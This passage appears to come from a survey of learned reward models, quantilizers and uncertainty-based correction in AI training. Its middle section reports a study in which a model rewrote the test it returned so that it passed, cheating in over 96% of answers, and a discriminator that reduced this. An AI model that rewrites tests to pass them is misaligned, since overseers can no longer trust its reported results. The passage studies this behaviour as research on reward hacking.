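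*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also shows that the learned reward depends on which student answers the discriminator trains against, and it adds persistent comparisons to make the reward more stable. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes a related problem, in which the critic was reduced to guessing as the policy approached the expert, and training became unstable. The researchers had the critic compare pairs of answers, allowed ties, and kept past answers for its training. On an arithmetic puzzle, the policy reached 54.4% accuracy, compared with 57.7% using a program that checks answers and 40.7% from fine-tuning.

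Continually updating the reward doesn't guarantee good results either. Fanconi and colleagues also updated their reward during training, and their policies beat fine-tuning in 7 of 9 settings when they used the best of three ways of spacing rewards through an answer. With one model on school arithmetic, scoring only the end of each solution gave 85.8% accuracy and scoring every token gave 38.4%, compared with 70.1% from fine-tuning. In some runs, the learned reward rose without a lasting gain in accuracy, and this happened more often when the reward was applied to many tokens. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the instability to the critic's errors on individual tokens.

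### Programmed tests and learned rewards

A language model that cheats on an automated test exploits a flawed program, which is a different problem from exploiting a reward learned from people. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studied both kinds of reward together. A model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle and return two files, its solution and an unchanged test. During training, the model earned a reward if its solution passed the returned test, so it could also earn the reward by rewriting the test.

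Ordinary reinforcement learning on this reward led to cheating in over 96% of answers at every KL penalty the researchers tried. One possible reason is that 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. If the fine-tuned starting model also cheated 10% of the time, a policy could cheat every time with a KL divergence from that model of only $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. At the strongest penalty weight, 0.01, that subtracts about 0.02 from a reward of 1.

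Damani and colleagues then multiplied the test result by the score of a discriminator that kept learning to distinguish the model's files from the demonstrations. Cheating rose briefly around step 30, then fell to about 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. They suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognize it as typical of the model. Adding the two rewards worked much less well than multiplying them, because a model caught cheating still received credit for passing the test.

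In this case, a learned reward protected against errors in a programmed one. The result depends on demonstrations that mostly show the intended behavior and on a discriminator that keeps learning. Damani and colleagues don't claim that the method will always prevent cheating. Cheating on programmed tests shows that optimizers are good at finding loopholes, but a programmer could close this one by running a protected copy of the test. A learned reward that overrates answers in many different ways has no equally simple fix.

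### Whether a bounded improvement is enough

The last premise is that limiting optimization sacrifices too much performance. For many purposes, doing somewhat better than the demonstrators may be enough. Quantilizers and best-of-$n$ sampling offer this with a known limit on how much the average error can grow. For example, choosing the best of 16 answers can increase it at most 16-fold.

The gains from such weak optimization range from small to substantial. When Wiliński and colleagues used a reward fitted once to choose among 16 answers from a 20-billion-parameter model, the judge preferred the chosen answer to a random one in 58.2% of non-tied comparisons. They think the gain was modest because the answers were often similar. Fanconi and colleagues' rewards improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings, by up to 17.4 percentage points. In *Escaping the Verifier*, a tournament among 16 answers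 raised a small model's accuracy on harder mathematics from 41.3% to 53.6%.

The limit holds only if optimization stays weak overall. Suppose a developer picks the best of 16 answers to each prompt, trains the model to produce answers like the chosen ones, and repeats. After five rounds, an answer could be $16^5$, or about a million, times more likely than at the start.

Bounded improvement also works only where good options already appear among the candidates. That is plausible for answering medical questions or cleaning a kitchen, but less so for Christiano's examples of designing a city or running a company, where the hope is for decisions that no available expert would make. The pessimistic premise is much stronger in those cases, because the reward has to score options far from anything the demonstrators would have tried.

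### Staying uncertain and continuing to ask

Stuart Russell and his colleagues propose dropping the assumption that the data are fixed. In their approach, the system tries to maximize the person's reward, but it treats that reward as unknown and keeps learning about it from what the person does. Inverse reward design applies the same idea to rewards that someone has written down.

Uncertainty gives such a system a reason to accept correction. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that mopping the study is worth 1 to the owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −1. Mopping without asking has an expected value of 0.2, and leaving the room alone has a value of 0. If the robot asks first and the owner always answers correctly, the expected value is 0.6, since the robot mops only when it should. More generally, if the robot gives probability $p$ to the good case and the owner answers wrongly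 with probability $e$, asking is worth

$$p(1-e) - (1-p)e = p - e$$

With $p = 0.6$, asking beats acting alone as long as the owner is wrong less than 40% of the time.

The advantage disappears if the robot is too confident. With $p = 0.99$ and an owner who errs 5% of the time, acting alone seems to be worth 0.98 and asking only 0.94. A robot with that belief won't ask, even if the belief is false. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work showing that a wrong model of a person's reward can lead to highly confident but disastrous decisions. The robot that lacked a cleanliness sensor became more certain about wetness as its data grew, so a large fixed dataset could make this problem worse. To keep asking when it should, the robot has to allow that its whole model of the person could be wrong.

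Under this proposal, fixed data provide a starting point, and later answers from people cover situations the data missed. This helps more with gaps in human experience than with separating goals from mistakes. If the owner tells the robot to leave the chairs alone, the robot still needs some assumption about people to tell whether the owner wants the chairs left where they are or just doesn't want the bother of moving them back.
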